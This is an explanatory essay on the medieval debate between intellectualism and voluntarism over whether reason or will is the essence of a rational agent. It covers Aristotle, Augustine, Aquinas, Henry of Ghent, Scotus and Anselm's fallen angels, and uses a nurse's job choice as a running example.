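# Is Reason or Will the Essence of a Rational Agent?

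## What are intellect and will, and what does it mean to call one of them the essence of an agent?

A rational agent is a being that can act for reasons. It can consider what to do, decide, and act on the decision. Human beings are the standard example. Philosophers commonly credit such agents with an intellect (or reason), for knowing and judging, and a will, for choosing and acting, and they have long disagreed about which is primary. Historians of medieval thought call the two sides intellectualism and voluntarism. Intellectualists hold that what a person's intellect judges good explains what she chooses. Voluntarists hold that the will is primary and that the intellect's judgement does not determine the choice. The dispute bears on whether an agent's values come from its reasoning or from drives and choices that no reasoning produced.

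### The terms

A nurse works in the town where she grew up. A hospital in another city offers her a better-paid job, and she has two weeks to reply.

Her *intellect* is her power to know, judge and draw conclusions, including conclusions about what to do. She uses it to compare the two salaries after rent and to conclude that she ought to take the post. Reasoning about what to do is called *practical reason*. Her *will* is her power to choose, to intend and to carry an action through. She uses it to decide to accept the post and to stick to that decision over a bad weekend. A single act of the will, such as the decision, is called a *volition*. Philosophers dispute whether the will is a separate power or only a name for intellect and desire working together, and this definition of the will leaves the question open.

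A *desire* is a state that inclines an agent to bring something about. The nurse wants a larger flat, and she wants to ring a letting agent only because she has worked out that a call might get her one. A *drive* is a standing motivational tendency that reasoning did not produce. Hunger is a drive, and the nurse's attachment to the place where her family lives may be another.

A *final end* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The nurse may want the money to get the flat, and the flat so that her mother can stay, but eventually this chain of reasons ends in something she wants for its own sake. Aristotle starts the *Nicomachean Ethics* with the idea that every action seems to aim at some good. He then arranges a person's ends in a hierarchy under a single highest one, *eudaimonia* (happiness or flourishing). The definition used here is looser because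 it allows an agent several final ends, which may conflict.

"Will" is the most ambiguous of these terms, and Horn (2025), in *Rational Will, Free Will*, distinguishes three uses of it. In the appetitive use, a will is an inclination that a person finds in herself, as when a tired man wants to go to bed. In the decisionist use, it is the ability to make a decision, which a person produces herself and must answer for. Horn's example is a last will and testament, which people respect however odd its contents. In the dynamic use, it is strength of purpose, which a "weak-willed" person has too little of. The nurse could feel drawn to the city, decide on it, and still be too irresolute to post the letter. The definition above includes decision and strength of purpose in the will, but counts mere inclination as desire.

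Horn is inclined to think that ancient and medieval philosophers lacked the dynamic use, and that it belongs mainly to the nineteenth century. Richard Sorabji's *The Concept of Will* provides evidence against this, at least for antiquity. Plato attributed something very like will-power to the spirited part of the soul, and the Stoic Posidonius described emotions so strong that a person's will cannot master them.

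Writers on the subject often describe the power, rather than the person, as acting, and say that "the intellect" judges or "the will" refuses. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, did too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, he meant this as shorthand for a person judging with her intellect and choosing with her will.

### Four questions that the dispute runs together

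Asking whether reason or will comes first can mean asking what moves an agent to act, what sets its final ends, which part of the agent is the agent itself, or what makes it free. The nurse's case shows how these questions differ.

Suppose she concludes on a Monday that the new post is better on every count she cares about, but does nothing until the Friday of the following week, when she makes up her mind and signs. Her decision seems to have moved her, so the answer to the question about movement seems to be "will". An intellectualist can reply that she was not wholly convinced until that Friday, and the example does not rule that out.

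She may have come to care about these considerations in different ways. She never reasoned her way into wanting to be near her mother, so a drive seems to have set that end. She may have come to value further training by thinking about what a good working life consists of, in which case reasoning contributed. The question about ends can therefore have a mixed answer even for one person.

On the train she feels homesick and nearly turns back. She later tells her sister that this was just homesickness, and not really her. She is identifying herself with her reason, because she counts her considered judgement as herself and the pull towards home as something that happens to her.

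A friend might place her freedom in her intellect, because she could see the reasons against the post as well as those for it, so no single consideration forced her conclusion. Another friend might place it in her will, because she could still have refused after reaching that conclusion.

The claim that a person's will moved her is consistent with the claim that she is her reason. The first names a cause of her movement, while the second says what counts as her, and a cause of her movements might lie outside that. An argument that answers one of the four questions therefore needs further premises before it bears on another, and this affects how to read the old texts. *Intellectualism and voluntarism* (2009), a chapter in a Cambridge history of medieval philosophy, places the fiercest period of the medieval debate between the late 1260s and the early 1300s. The disputants then took it for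 granted that human beings are free, and argued over whether intellect or will is ultimately responsible for that freedom. Settling that dispute would not by itself establish what sets a person's final ends.

### Three senses of "essence"

On the weakest reading, the essence of an agent is whatever it cannot lack and still be an agent. We can test whether a power is essential by imagining the nurse without it. If she couldn't choose, she could only advise herself, knowing what would be best and never doing it. If she couldn't judge, she might still move about, but nobody could say she had a reason for going where she went. If neither case leaves us with an agent, both powers are essential in this sense, and this reading doesn't favor either side.

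On a second reading, the essence is the feature that explains the others. A triangle on a flat surface must have both three straight sides and angles that sum to 180 degrees, but geometers derive the angle sum from its being a flat figure with three straight sides. If reason is the essence of an agent, the nurse's desires and choices would follow from what she judges good. If will is the essence, her desires and choices would explain what she bothers to think about, and perhaps what she concludes.

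On the most ambitious reading, an agent's essence is what the agent fundamentally is, as water is fundamentally H₂O. The agent would then *be* its intellect or its will, and everything else about it would be a tool or a product of that faculty. This reading is the hardest to settle by observation, because two people can agree about everything the nurse thinks, wants and does and still disagree about whether the nurse is intellect or will.

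Nearly everyone agrees that an agent needs both intellect and will. The medieval authors all gave important roles to both, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but disagreed over which was primary. One can be primary even if both are needed, because a choice might require both a judgement and a desire while one of these depends on the other for its existence or direction.

In Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that action originates in choice, and choice in desire together with reasoning about how to reach an end. Intellect by itself "moves nothing"; only practical intellect, which is directed at an end, does. Pursuing and avoiding are to desire what affirming and denying are to thought. A choice is good when the reasoning is true, the desire is right, and the person desires what the reasoning supports. Aristotle concludes that choice is "either desiderative reason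 or ratiocinative desire", meaning intellect that desires or desire that reasons, and that a human being is an origin of action of this kind.

The formula reads equally well in both directions, so it ranks neither component above the other. To rank them, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites another work, the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle writes that desire follows opinion and that thinking is the starting point. On that basis it classes him as an intellectualist, for whom reasoning shapes the action and desire, which naturally tends towards what a person takes to be good, motivates it. The classification is reasonable, but it depends on the *Metaphysics* line. A reader who thought motivating an action mattered more than shaping it could accept the whole formula and still rank desire first.

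Aristotle is less even-handed on the question of identity. In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, while discussing whether a good person should love himself most, he argues that a city is most properly its most authoritative element, and that the same is true of a person. He adds that people describe someone as having or lacking self-control according to whether his understanding rules, and that they regard the things he does from reason as most fully his own. He concludes that each person is his understanding, or is so "more than anything else". The comparison with a city helps only a reader who already accepts that the understanding has the highest authority in a person, which a voluntarist would deny. The remarks about ordinary speech give more independent support, but they don't establish that people are right to talk about self-control this way.

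Aristotle answers "both" when the question is what starts an action, and "the understanding" when the question is what a person is. In Book IX, he contrasts the understanding with passion and appetite, not with a will, and many historians doubt that he had a concept of the will.

### Where the concept of the will came from

Aristotle had concepts close to that of the will, including wish (*boulēsis*), a rational desire for ends, and choice (*prohairesis*), a desire for the means that a person identifies by deliberating. Sorabji's example of choice is a policy of eating dry food, which someone might adopt after working out that it leads to health.

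Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle had a concept of the will. René-Antoine Gauthier, a French scholar of Aristotle, wrote that the will does not exist in Aristotle's psychology, and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre extended this claim to every pre-Christian author. Karen Margrethe Nielsen cites both judgements but argues against them. She also reports the view of Michael Frede, a historian of ancient philosophy, that a thinker has a concept of the will only if he holds that whatever people do voluntarily they do through an act of will. Aristotle does not meet this condition, because he counts what children and animals do as voluntary but denies them deliberate choice. Sorabji adds that when Aristotle describes people who do not abide by their choices, he writes of appetite fighting reason and never mentions a weak will.

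Much of this disagreement comes from what each historian counts as a will. Horn argues from the *Gorgias* that Plato already had the concept of a will as a rational desire for the good. Socrates claims there that tyrants who kill and banish their rivals do what seems best to them but not what they want, because they want their real good and are mistaken about what it is. But Horn does not find the concept of a will as a power to decide either way, even knowingly for the worse, in Plato's considered view or in Aristotle.

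Sorabji asks when the various functions that people now group under the will came together, rather than who invented it. Plato's *Republic* contains two of the main ones but does not connect them. One is will-power, shown when the spirited part of the soul herds the appetites like reason's sheepdog. The other is freedom and responsibility, which souls have when they choose their next lives. Sorabji gives most of the credit for joining these functions to Augustine, the North African bishop who wrote from the late fourth century. In Augustine's account, the will belongs to the rational soul, makes free choices, carries responsibility and struggles against lust. It can be perverted, turning away from God through pride. It is present in everything a person does, even under threat, since he prefers acting to suffering the alternative. It also plays a part in attention, imagination and belief.

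Scholars disagree about when the concept of will first appeared. Dihle (1982), in *The Theory of Will in Classical Antiquity*, held that no Greek thinker used a concept of will independent of intellect and emotion, and he also credited Augustine with introducing it. Frede (2011), in *A Free Will*, replied that Augustine took most of his thinking on the subject from Epictetus, a Stoic of the first and second centuries, who said that a tyrant could chain his leg but not even Zeus could conquer his will. Horn objects that for Epictetus only the wise are free, which leaves almost nobody with a free will, and that such a will never chooses badly. The objection identifies a real difference, but it depends on Horn's requirement that a free will must be able to do wrong. Frede instead considered people free if nothing in the outside world makes a good life impossible for them. The Cambridge chapter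 on *Intellectualism and voluntarism* dates the will, as a power distinct from both intellect and sensory appetite, to the later Middle Ages.

Sorabji doubts that bundling these functions together was an improvement. He thinks philosophers can discuss freedom without appealing to a will, and can describe will-power as the effort to act on the desires one approves of. If he is right, "the will is the essence of an agent" has no single meaning until someone specifies which of the bundled functions they mean.

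Augustine mainly needed the will to make people the first cause of their own bad choices, because he wanted to explain how evil could enter a world that God made without God being the author of that evil. In a passage of the *City of God* that Horn discusses, he imagines two men alike in body and temperament who see the same beautiful person and feel the same temptation. One gives in and the other does not. Augustine considers the possible causes (the beauty, the flesh, the disposition, a whisper from an evil spirit), finds each equally present in both men, and concludes that only their wills differ and that nothing further causes the bad will. But he does not stipulate that the two men judge alike at the moment of temptation, so an intellectualist can reply that one of them, for that instant, thought the pleasure worth having. To rule out this reply, Augustine would need an example of a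 man who clearly judges the pleasure bad at that very moment and takes it anyway.

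## Can the will choose against what the intellect judges best?

Augustine's story of the two tempted men left open whether a person can judge one course best and freely choose another, a question that thirteenth-century theologians took up. Aquinas thought that judgement shapes choice, and that people are free because their judgement can reach different conclusions. Henry of Ghent and John Duns Scotus thought that a choice tied so closely to judgement would not be free.

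### One action in Aquinas's sequence

In the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas divides a human action into pairs of acts, in which the will responds to an act of the intellect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts up to twelve acts and illustrates them with a woman who sees a travel poster for Rome and eventually hails a taxi to the airport. The same sequence fits the nurse, if we suppose the city hospital also offers specialist training.

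| Act of intellect | Act of will | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Apprehending something as good | Wishing for it | She reads about the training and thinks how good it would be |
| Considering how it suits her | Enjoying the prospect | She pictures herself doing the work and likes the idea |
| Judging it worth pursuing | Intending it | Nothing seems to stand in the way, so she sets out to get the training |
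| Taking counsel (deliberating) about means | Consenting to the acceptable ones | She could take the city post or an evening course at home, and would accept either |
| Judging which means is better | Choosing it | The evening course would take six years, so she settles on the post |
| Commanding the action | Using the body to carry it out | She tells herself to sign the letter, and signs |

Aquinas does not think that people consciously go through all twelve steps. They can usually skip counsel and consent when only one means is available, and they can stop early, like someone who enjoys the thought of a trip she can't afford. Daniel Westberg, a modern interpreter whom the encyclopedia follows, reduces the sequence to intention, decision and execution. In his view, the nurse's judgement that the post is better and her choice of it are a single decision, and he warns against imagining that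 the intellect judges first and the will then decides whether to accept the judgement.

Westberg's reading draws support from Aquinas's discussion of whether choice belongs to reason or to the will (New Advent's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will*). Aquinas compares choice to a brave act done out of love for God. The act is materially one of courage, because the person exercises courage, but formally one of love, because love gives it its purpose. A choice is likewise materially an act of the will and formally an act of reason. The nurse's will supplies the movement towards a good, and her reason directs it towards this post in particular. Aquinas concludes that choice is in substance an act of the will, since comparing two options is not yet choosing one.

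### Why Aquinas thinks the choice is free

In New Advent's *Question 10. The manner in which the will is moved*, Aquinas distinguishes whether the will acts at all, which he calls the *exercise* of its act, from what it wills when it does act, which he calls the *specification* of the act. His answer to whether reason, if it gives the choice its form, also dictates the choice depends on this distinction.

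Aquinas explains the difference by comparing the will to sight. A coloured object makes an open eye see it, but a person can look away. If the object were coloured only in part, she could also look at the uncoloured part and so fail to see it. Goodness is to the will what colour is to sight. No object can compel the exercise of the will, because a person can always stop thinking about it. As for specification, only an object that is good in every respect would leave her unable to will the opposite, and Aquinas thinks that object is happiness. Every other good lacks something. The city post pays better but is far from the nurse's mother, so the nurse can see it as something to accept or refuse. She can even see some good in not deciding yet.

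Aquinas therefore explains free choice by saying that reason can reach different judgements about any limited good. He considers the objection that reason sometimes has to reach a particular conclusion, as when someone follows a proof. He replies, in the text on New Advent, that decisions concern matters that could turn out either way, and that people can usually reach an end by more than one means. The nurse's judgement about the post is open in this way, because she has no proof that she must take it.

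But something must explain why she dwells on the salary and not on her mother. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas holds that a person uses her will throughout deliberation, both to direct her attention and to decide whether to keep deliberating. Each of those decisions would need its own judgement, which could start an infinite regress. The encyclopedia's answer is that the regress never actually happens, because people do stop and act. That is true, but it does not explain what settled the first decision about where to look. Aquinas traces the will's movement back to God and argues, in the text on New Advent, that God moves the will without making what it wills necessary. Anyone who does not share his theology cannot use this reply.

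### The voluntarist argument

Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308, argued that people would not be free if Aquinas were right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Free Will* reports his argument, which we can set out in steps:

1. A person chooses freely only if she controls her choice.
2. Her judgement about what to do fixes her choice.
3. The evidence she has fixes her judgement.
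4. She does not control what that evidence supports.
5. Therefore she does not control her choice, and does not choose freely.

Scotus believed that people choose freely, so he rejected the claim that judgement fixes choice. He defended the claim that evidence fixes judgement by pointing to ordinary beliefs. Someone with normal eyesight who looks at a table can't help believing that there is a table in front of her. She can change what she will believe by carrying the table out of the room or reading a book on an unfamiliar subject, but she still can't choose what she then believes. People need beliefs that work this way because they could not survive if they believed whatever they liked.

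Albert the Great, who taught Aquinas, had already argued that the world constrains the intellect in this way, but he did not conclude that freedom comes from the will. A hungry sheep in a field of grass eats, whereas a hungry person can refuse food because she is about to have a blood test. Albert thought that refusing for a reason requires a cognitive power, and that the will is not one. He therefore proposed a third power, *liberum arbitrium* (free decision), which chooses between what the intellect judges and what the will prefers. Few others accepted this third power, but Albert's view shows that someone can accept Scotus's point about belief without becoming a voluntarist.

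An intellectualist can most easily reject the claim that evidence fixes judgement. Comparing two jobs is unlike seeing a table, because the evidence may leave a careful person undecided. Aquinas says that necessary truths compel the intellect's assent, but that matters which could be true or false do not (New Advent). He must then explain what completes the judgement. If the nurse's will completes it, by keeping her attention on the salary, he has conceded most of the voluntarist's position. If nothing does, her judgement is as unexplained as any choice that Scotus would call free.

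According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the medieval disputants agreed that an action is not free if prior causes determine it, so they could not answer the argument as a modern reader might, by saying that a person controls her choice precisely when it follows from her own assessment of the evidence. Anselm of Canterbury, writing around two centuries before Scotus, did however deny that freedom requires the ability to act otherwise. He argued that God and the good angels are free even though they cannot do wrong, and he defined freedom as the ability to keep one's will upright for the sake of uprightness itself.

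### Henry of Ghent's lord and lamp-bearer

Henry of Ghent, a theologian at Paris who died in 1293, had used much the same argument before Scotus. Hoffmann (2020), in *Voluntarism and the Condemnation of Intellectualism*, describes Henry's theory of free will as the most influential of its time. Henry argues that the intellect does not control its own act, so any control a person has over what she does must come from her will. He infers that she can choose contrary to her judgement of what is best. In his view, she cannot choose unless her intellect presents an object, but that object does not produce her choice.

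Henry's best-known image comes from the fourteenth question of his first *Quodlibet*, a record of public disputations on miscellaneous topics, where he considers whether the will is a higher power than the intellect. Prieto López (2022), in *Intelecto y voluntad en Enrique de Gante según algunas Quaestiones quodlibetales*, sets out Henry's distinction between two ways of directing someone. A lord directs his servant with authority, while a servant directs his lord by walking ahead at night with a lamp so that the lord does not fall. Henry holds that the intellect directs the will only as the servant directs the lord, and that the will directs the intellect with a lord's authority.

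The image allows that a person needs to see where she is going, while denying that seeing the road settles where she goes. Henry gives three arguments for ranking the will higher:

- The will's best disposition is charity, which Saint Paul places above the other spiritual gifts, while the intellect's is wisdom.
- The will sets the soul's other powers to work. It can order reason to consider a matter or to stop, and what moves something is nobler than what it moves.
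- The will's object is the good without qualification, which is the ultimate end. The intellect's object is truth, which is only one particular good and serves that end.

The appeal to charity will persuade only readers who accept Paul's ranking. The obvious reply to the argument about moving is that the intellect seems to move the will by showing it something worth having. Henry answers that showing someone an end moves her only metaphorically, and that truly moving her means setting her to work. Prieto López sees a new idea of causation here, in which only what produces or pushes is properly a cause, and an end is a cause only loosely speaking. Aristotelians counted ends as causes in their own right. Much of the dispute over which power moves the other therefore depends on what counts as a cause.

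In his ninth *Quodlibet*, Henry comes closer to Aquinas than the image suggests. He agrees that the intellect specifies what the will wills, and that an attractive object arouses the will. But he insists that only the will brings about its own act, because if the intellect did, a person could not refuse the object. Aquinas assigns command to reason, as in the last row of the table, whereas Henry assigns it to the will, arguing that a person can will against what her reason dictates and even force her reason to abandon its judgement. This last claim is hard to reconcile with his starting point. If a person can make her reason agree with what she wants, the evidence does not fix her judgement, which weakens one of the grounds for denying that the intellect is free.

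### The Paris condemnation of 1277

On 7 March 1277, Étienne Tempier, bishop of Paris, condemned 219 propositions. His main target was the teaching of Siger of Brabant and others in the faculty of arts who followed Aristotle even where he conflicted with Christian doctrine. Henry himself reports that he served on the commission that advised the bishop. Prieto López translates several condemned propositions about the will, which the university's published records number as follows:

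- The soul wills nothing unless something else moves it, and the desired object is the total cause of the will's movement (194).
- The will is in itself undetermined between opposites, as matter is, and the desired object determines it as an agent determines matter (135).
- The will necessarily follows what reason firmly believes, and this necessity is the will's own nature, not compulsion (163).
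- A human being's will necessarily follows what he knows, as an animal's appetite does (159).
- Once someone has concluded what to do, his will does not remain free (158).

Prieto López attributes much of the list to Henry. There is good evidence that Henry was on the commission, but his authorship of particular articles is inferred from how closely they match his views. Prieto López also argues that the condemnation of the proposition that all the good open to human beings lies in the intellectual virtues supports the primacy of the will. That goes too far, because someone who denies the proposition need only believe that some human good lies elsewhere.

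The articles on the will exclude less than they may seem. Article 194 makes the object the *total* cause of willing, so a theologian could reject it and still hold that the object, or the intellect's grasp of it, is a partial cause. How far the list applied to Aquinas, who had died three years earlier, is also uncertain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Tempier did not name him, although some of the condemned propositions came from his work. Aquinas would have denied that the will necessarily follows knowledge as an animal's appetite does, because he thought that a person can reconsider any limited good. He would have found it harder to say in what sense a person's will remains free once she has finally concluded what to do. The condemnation made these positions risky to teach without refuting them, and many later theologians looked for freedom in the will itself.

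### Can the will move itself?

If neither the object nor the judgement causes a choice, the will must cause it. Godfrey of Fontaines, who taught theology at Paris from 1285, replied that nothing can move itself. The principle comes from Aristotle's physics. Cold water can become hot, but only something already hot can heat it, and water can't be actually hot while it is only potentially hot. Likewise, a will that is not yet choosing lacks the act it would have to give itself. Godfrey concluded that the object, as the intellect presents it, moves the will. He objected to making an exception for the will because he thought the principle was better established than any theory of freedom that needed the exception.

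Henry had proposed such an exception. As Prieto López explains, he restricted the principle to bodies, which move only when something outside them moves them. In the will, which is spiritual, the mover and the thing moved are one reality that we separate only in thought. But this does not resolve Godfrey's difficulty, which was how one thing could both have an act and lack it. Aquinas had a less drastic answer. A person who already wills an end can move herself to will the means, because she is already willing in one respect and only able to will in another. The nurse's settled wish for training could move her to choose the post without breaking Godfrey's principle. This does not explain how she could reject the post while judging it the best means, which is the case that interested Henry.

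Intellectualists also objected that a will independent of judgement would be blind, because willing always has an object and only the intellect can supply it. The voluntarists agreed with this much, and Scotus accepted the maxim that people will nothing they have not first known. The objection has more force once the intellect has supplied several options. Suppose the nurse judges that she should take the post but refuses it. Her judgement can't explain the refusal, because it favoured taking the post. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scotus thought that no further explanation exists and that the will simply chooses. The encyclopedia calls this the arbitrariness objection, and notes that Aquinas avoids it by keeping choice tied to the agent's reasons.

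*The Primacy of the Will*, a Gifford Lecture on Scotus, presents the worry as a dilemma. If the will can weigh the intellect's verdict, then the will seems to be a kind of intellect, and whatever determines the intellect will determine the will too. If it can't, it is hard to see why the verdict should make any difference, and free choices would be random. Scotus's response relies on what he called a formal distinction. Intellect and will are a single mind, and not even God could separate them, but they are two real aspects of it and not just two names. The lecturer argues that choices are not random because intellect and will are one mind, and that judgement does not determine choice because they are distinct aspects. This describes the relation Scotus needs between the two powers, but it does not explain how a verdict can influence a choice without settling it.

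### Scotus on which power is rational

Scotus applies Aristotle's test for rational powers to the intellect. In Book IX of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes rational from non-rational powers by whether they can produce opposite effects. Heat can only heat, but a doctor's knowledge can produce either health or sickness. Aquinas relies on the same test when he argues that the will, as a rational power, is open to opposites.

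In his *Questions on the Metaphysics* (Book IX, question 15), Scotus distinguishes the intellect from the will by how each produces its act. When someone understands a proof, her intellect can't withhold assent or believe the opposite. In this respect it works as heat does. Even if nothing else in the situation changes, her will can will an object or refrain, and can choose that object or its opposite. If a rational power is one that can produce opposites, the will is the rational power in the strict sense. The intellect is rational only in a qualified sense, because it shows the will the opposites it can choose between. The Gifford Lectures quote a similar contrast from his teaching at Paris, where he says that the practical intellect assents necessarily and the will freely.

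This conclusion depends partly on what "rational" means. If it means responsive to reasons, a power is not more rational because it can ignore them. The more substantial claim is that the intellect is not free to give or withhold its assent, which Aquinas had rejected for matters that could turn out either way. Scotus's case is strongest when the evidence is conclusive and weakest for choices like the nurse's, which require weighing goods that have no common measure.

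The argument gives Scotus a reply to those who thought that an undetermined power must wait for something else to determine it. Condemned article 135 compared the will to matter in this respect. Scotus answers that matter is undetermined because it lacks something, as a block of marble can't make itself a statue, whereas the will is undetermined because it has more than enough power for either of two acts, and so needs nothing added before it can act. If this is right, Godfrey's principle fails for the will. But having enough power for both acts doesn't explain why a person performs one of them, and Scotus's answer is again that the will is simply the kind of cause that determines itself.

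Scotus supported this view with a point about attention. A person can concentrate on something at the edge of her field of vision without moving her eyes. Scotus argued that she can likewise bring a thought from the edge of her mind to the centre by taking pleasure in it. Aquinas accepted something similar, and the two disagreed more sharply about perfect happiness. Aquinas thought that someone who saw the perfect good clearly, as the blessed see God, would necessarily will it. Scotus thought that even she could refrain from willing it, though she could not will against it. He explained the will's independence partly by saying that it is inclined to justice as well as to the person's own advantage.

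### Was Aquinas partly a voluntarist, and was Scotus an extreme one?

Some historians think that Aquinas moved towards voluntarism. *Is Aquinas a Voluntarist?* (Paluch 2016) traces the debate to Otto Lottin's studies of the 1920s and 1930s, and places the possible change around 1270. In his earlier work, Aquinas said that the intellect moves the will as an end does, by attracting it. In his later work, including the questions on choice, he gave the intellect the role of a formal cause, which makes the act the kind of act it is. He also described the will as a source of movement in its own right, and said that God, as first cause, sets the will in motion, rather than the intellect doing so.

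Scholars have classed this later position as voluntarist, intellectualist and something in between. Paluch argues that it agrees in substance with the earlier one, because Aquinas always treated free decision as one act of intellect and will together. The label then depends on whether a reader emphasises that the act is rooted in the will, that it can't occur without the intellect, or that the two work together. Aquinas nearly says this himself when, in the Gifford Lectures' paraphrase, he calls the will the root of freedom as the thing that is free and reason its root as the cause. Srdoc (2024), in *Freedom of the Human Will in Thomas Aquinas and Henry of Ghent*, still finds a clear difference from Henry, since Aquinas explains free decision by reason's indeterminacy and Henry by the will's ability to bring about its own act. That difference holds even if Paluch is right, because a will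 that moves itself need not be able to move against a settled judgement.

The lecturer in the Gifford Lectures argues that Scotus does not deserve his reputation as an extreme voluntarist, for whom a person can will in complete disregard of her intellect. Scotus wrote that the intellect's verdict inclines the will, and that going against the final judgement of practical reason is difficult but not impossible. When he gave the will primacy, he meant mainly that it has greater value, because love belongs to the will and loving God is better than knowing him. The will can have greater value even though it depends on prior knowledge, just as an end depends on the means that exist for its sake.

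The lecturer then calls Scotus's view the most intellectualist position open to anyone who believes in free will. Aquinas would not have accepted that description, because it assumes that a will that follows judgement is not free, which was the point in dispute. Historians disagree about Scotus's final view. At one stage he held that the intellect is a partial cause of willing, which gives it a larger role than Henry allowed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars, whose case Stephen Dumont examined in 2001, think he later came close to Henry's view that knowledge is only a precondition of choice, or at least came to find it as persuasive as his own earlier view.

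## Would an agent with a flawless intellect and no passions always choose well?

The nurse is a poor test of whether a person can choose against what she judges best, because if she turns down the post, an intellectualist can say that homesickness clouded her judgement or that she had not thought hard enough about the salary. Medieval theologians had a case that rules out most such explanations. In Christian teaching, some angels, led by Satan, rebelled against God. An angel is a mind without a body, so it has no hunger or fear to distort its thinking, and before the rebellion it had no false beliefs or bad habits either.

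### Why the case does not require belief in angels

Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, compares the case of the fallen angels to the thought experiments that philosophers use today. Whether any angel fell is a theological question, but people don't need to accept any revelation to consider the philosophical question of whether an agent with a flawless intellect and no passions could choose badly. The angels' first choice results only from thinking and willing, so it isolates the two powers in dispute.

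Aristotle thought people may act badly because they are ignorant of what is good, because a passion interferes with their practical thinking, or because a poor upbringing has left them with bad habits. None of these explanations applies to an angel making its first choice. Past wrongdoing can't explain the first sin either. Timpe (2018), in *The Arbitrariness of the Primal Sin*, gives the example of a glutton who finishes a carton of ice cream and goes back to the freezer for more. The disposition he has built up over years of overeating partly explains this, but whoever sinned first had no such history.

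This makes the case especially hard for intellectualists, who think that choice follows judgement and therefore that a bad choice requires a faulty judgement. They have to explain how a mind that God made without defect could judge wrongly. Hoffmann notes that a miscalculation about what is worth choosing is involuntary, so they also have to explain why the angel deserves blame.

An intellectualist who doesn't believe in the fall can reject the case. Aristotle would have found it absurd, because he thought bodiless minds are eternal and unchangeable. The thought experiment therefore can't prove that a flawless agent could choose badly, but anyone who denies this has to say which part of the description is impossible.

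### Augustine's search for a cause

In *Augustine on the Origin of Moral Evil*, an extract from Book XII of the *City of God*, Augustine asks what made the first evil will evil and rejects the possible answers in turn. A good will can't have made it evil, because then a good will would be the cause of sin. An earlier evil will can't have done so, because then the first evil will would not have been the first. The will can't have been evil from eternity either, because evil damages something good, which must already have existed.

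The only remaining candidate is a cause without a will. Anything equal or superior to an angel would have a good will of its own, so this cause would have to be inferior. But inferior things are also good, since God made them, and Augustine denies that a good thing can produce an evil will. An angel's will becomes evil because the angel turns from a higher good to a lower one, not because the lower one is evil. Augustine concludes that an evil will has no *efficient* cause, meaning that nothing produces it by acting.

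He uses the example of two men, who face the same temptation and differ only in their wills, to support this conclusion. A critic could reply that one of them briefly judged the pleasure worth having. That reply is less plausible for the angels, since no passion could have distorted their judgement, although an angel might still have stopped thinking about something it knew. The argument by elimination is also weak because it assumes that good cannot cause evil. A healthy appetite is good, yet it can lead someone to take another person's food.

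Augustine says an evil will has a "deficient" cause instead. Turning away from God is a failure, and looking for what produced it is like trying to see darkness or hear silence. Creatures can fail in this way because God made them out of nothing. That explains how an angel could fall, but not why one fell and another did not. Wood (2016), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, reads Augustine as answering that God gave the gift of perseverance to some angels but not to others. Wood objects that this makes the fall intelligible only by making God responsible for it.

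### Anselm's angel, one inclination at a time

Anselm takes up the same difficulty in *On the Fall of the Devil*, a dialogue from the 1080s between a teacher and a student. He argues that God offered perseverance to all the angels and that some did not accept it. To explain how an angel could refuse, he imagines God making one in stages and asks at each stage whether it could be just or unjust yet.

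Anselm imagines an angel to whom God has first given only a will for happiness, which later writers call the inclination to advantage. The angel wants happiness and whatever it thinks will bring it, and can want nothing else. The better it understands happiness, the more it wants, until it wants to be like God. If it can't have the higher goods, it will take the lowest pleasures it can get. Anselm doesn't call this angel unjust, because it could not have wanted anything else. With greater understanding, it would see better things to pursue but would still have no motive to hold back.

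Next, suppose God gives the angel only a will for justice. Anselm defines justice as keeping one's will as it ought to be, because it ought to be that way. This angel wants only what is fitting and never does wrong, but Anselm doesn't call it just either, since it too could not have wanted anything else.

Finally, God gives the angel both the will for happiness and the will for justice. The angel can now want more happiness than it ought to have, and it can also restrain that wish because it ought to. The will for justice limits the wish for happiness without abolishing it. The angel can keep or abandon justice only at this stage. Anselm calls the two inclinations "wills" in this dialogue and, according to *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?* (2017), began calling them *affectiones* (inclinations) only in a later work.

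Anselm does not identify what Satan chose instead of perseverance. Wood explains that it was a real good that would have benefited Satan, and that God later gave it to the angels who stood firm. Satan therefore wanted a good he was not yet permitted to have, rather than evil for its own sake.

Anselm argues that even Satan could not have known that God would actually punish the angels for sinning, though they knew they would deserve it. If Satan had been certain of punishment, he could not have willed what would make him miserable. An intellectualist could cite this as support, since on Anselm's own account knowing one more fact would have prevented the fall. But that knowledge would have stopped Satan because he wanted to be happy, and would not have made him care more about justice.

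### How Scotus uses the two inclinations

Two centuries later, Scotus returned to Anselm's angel and asked what a will would be like if it had only the inclination to advantage. He answered that such an angel would necessarily want whatever its intellect presented as advantageous, and want it as much as possible, just as an animal's appetite follows what the animal sees or smells. The angel would have no freedom, and nobody could blame it for what it wanted. Scotus thought the will would be no more than this if it were only an appetite for happiness directed by the intellect.

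A free agent therefore also needs an inclination to justice, which lets it love something for that thing's own sake and so moderate its pursuit of happiness. In Anselm's construction, the angel would be just as unable to choose otherwise if it had only this inclination. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, "Eudaemonism," Section 3.2.2*, a summary of a book by the philosopher John Hare, describes how Scotus applied the distinction to Lucifer. A person can love God independently of any relation to herself, love being united with God, or love the satisfaction she gets from the union. Lucifer started by loving the union, which is good to love, but came to love it excessively as his own advantage.

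Schumacher argues in *La teoría de las dos voluntades en la tradición franciscana* that Scotus's understanding of the two wills differs significantly from Anselm's, although Scotus named Anselm as his source. For example, Anselm thought that human beings lost the inclination to justice through Adam's sin and could recover it only by grace. Scotus thought that everyone is born with it, so he could make this inclination part of what a free will is.

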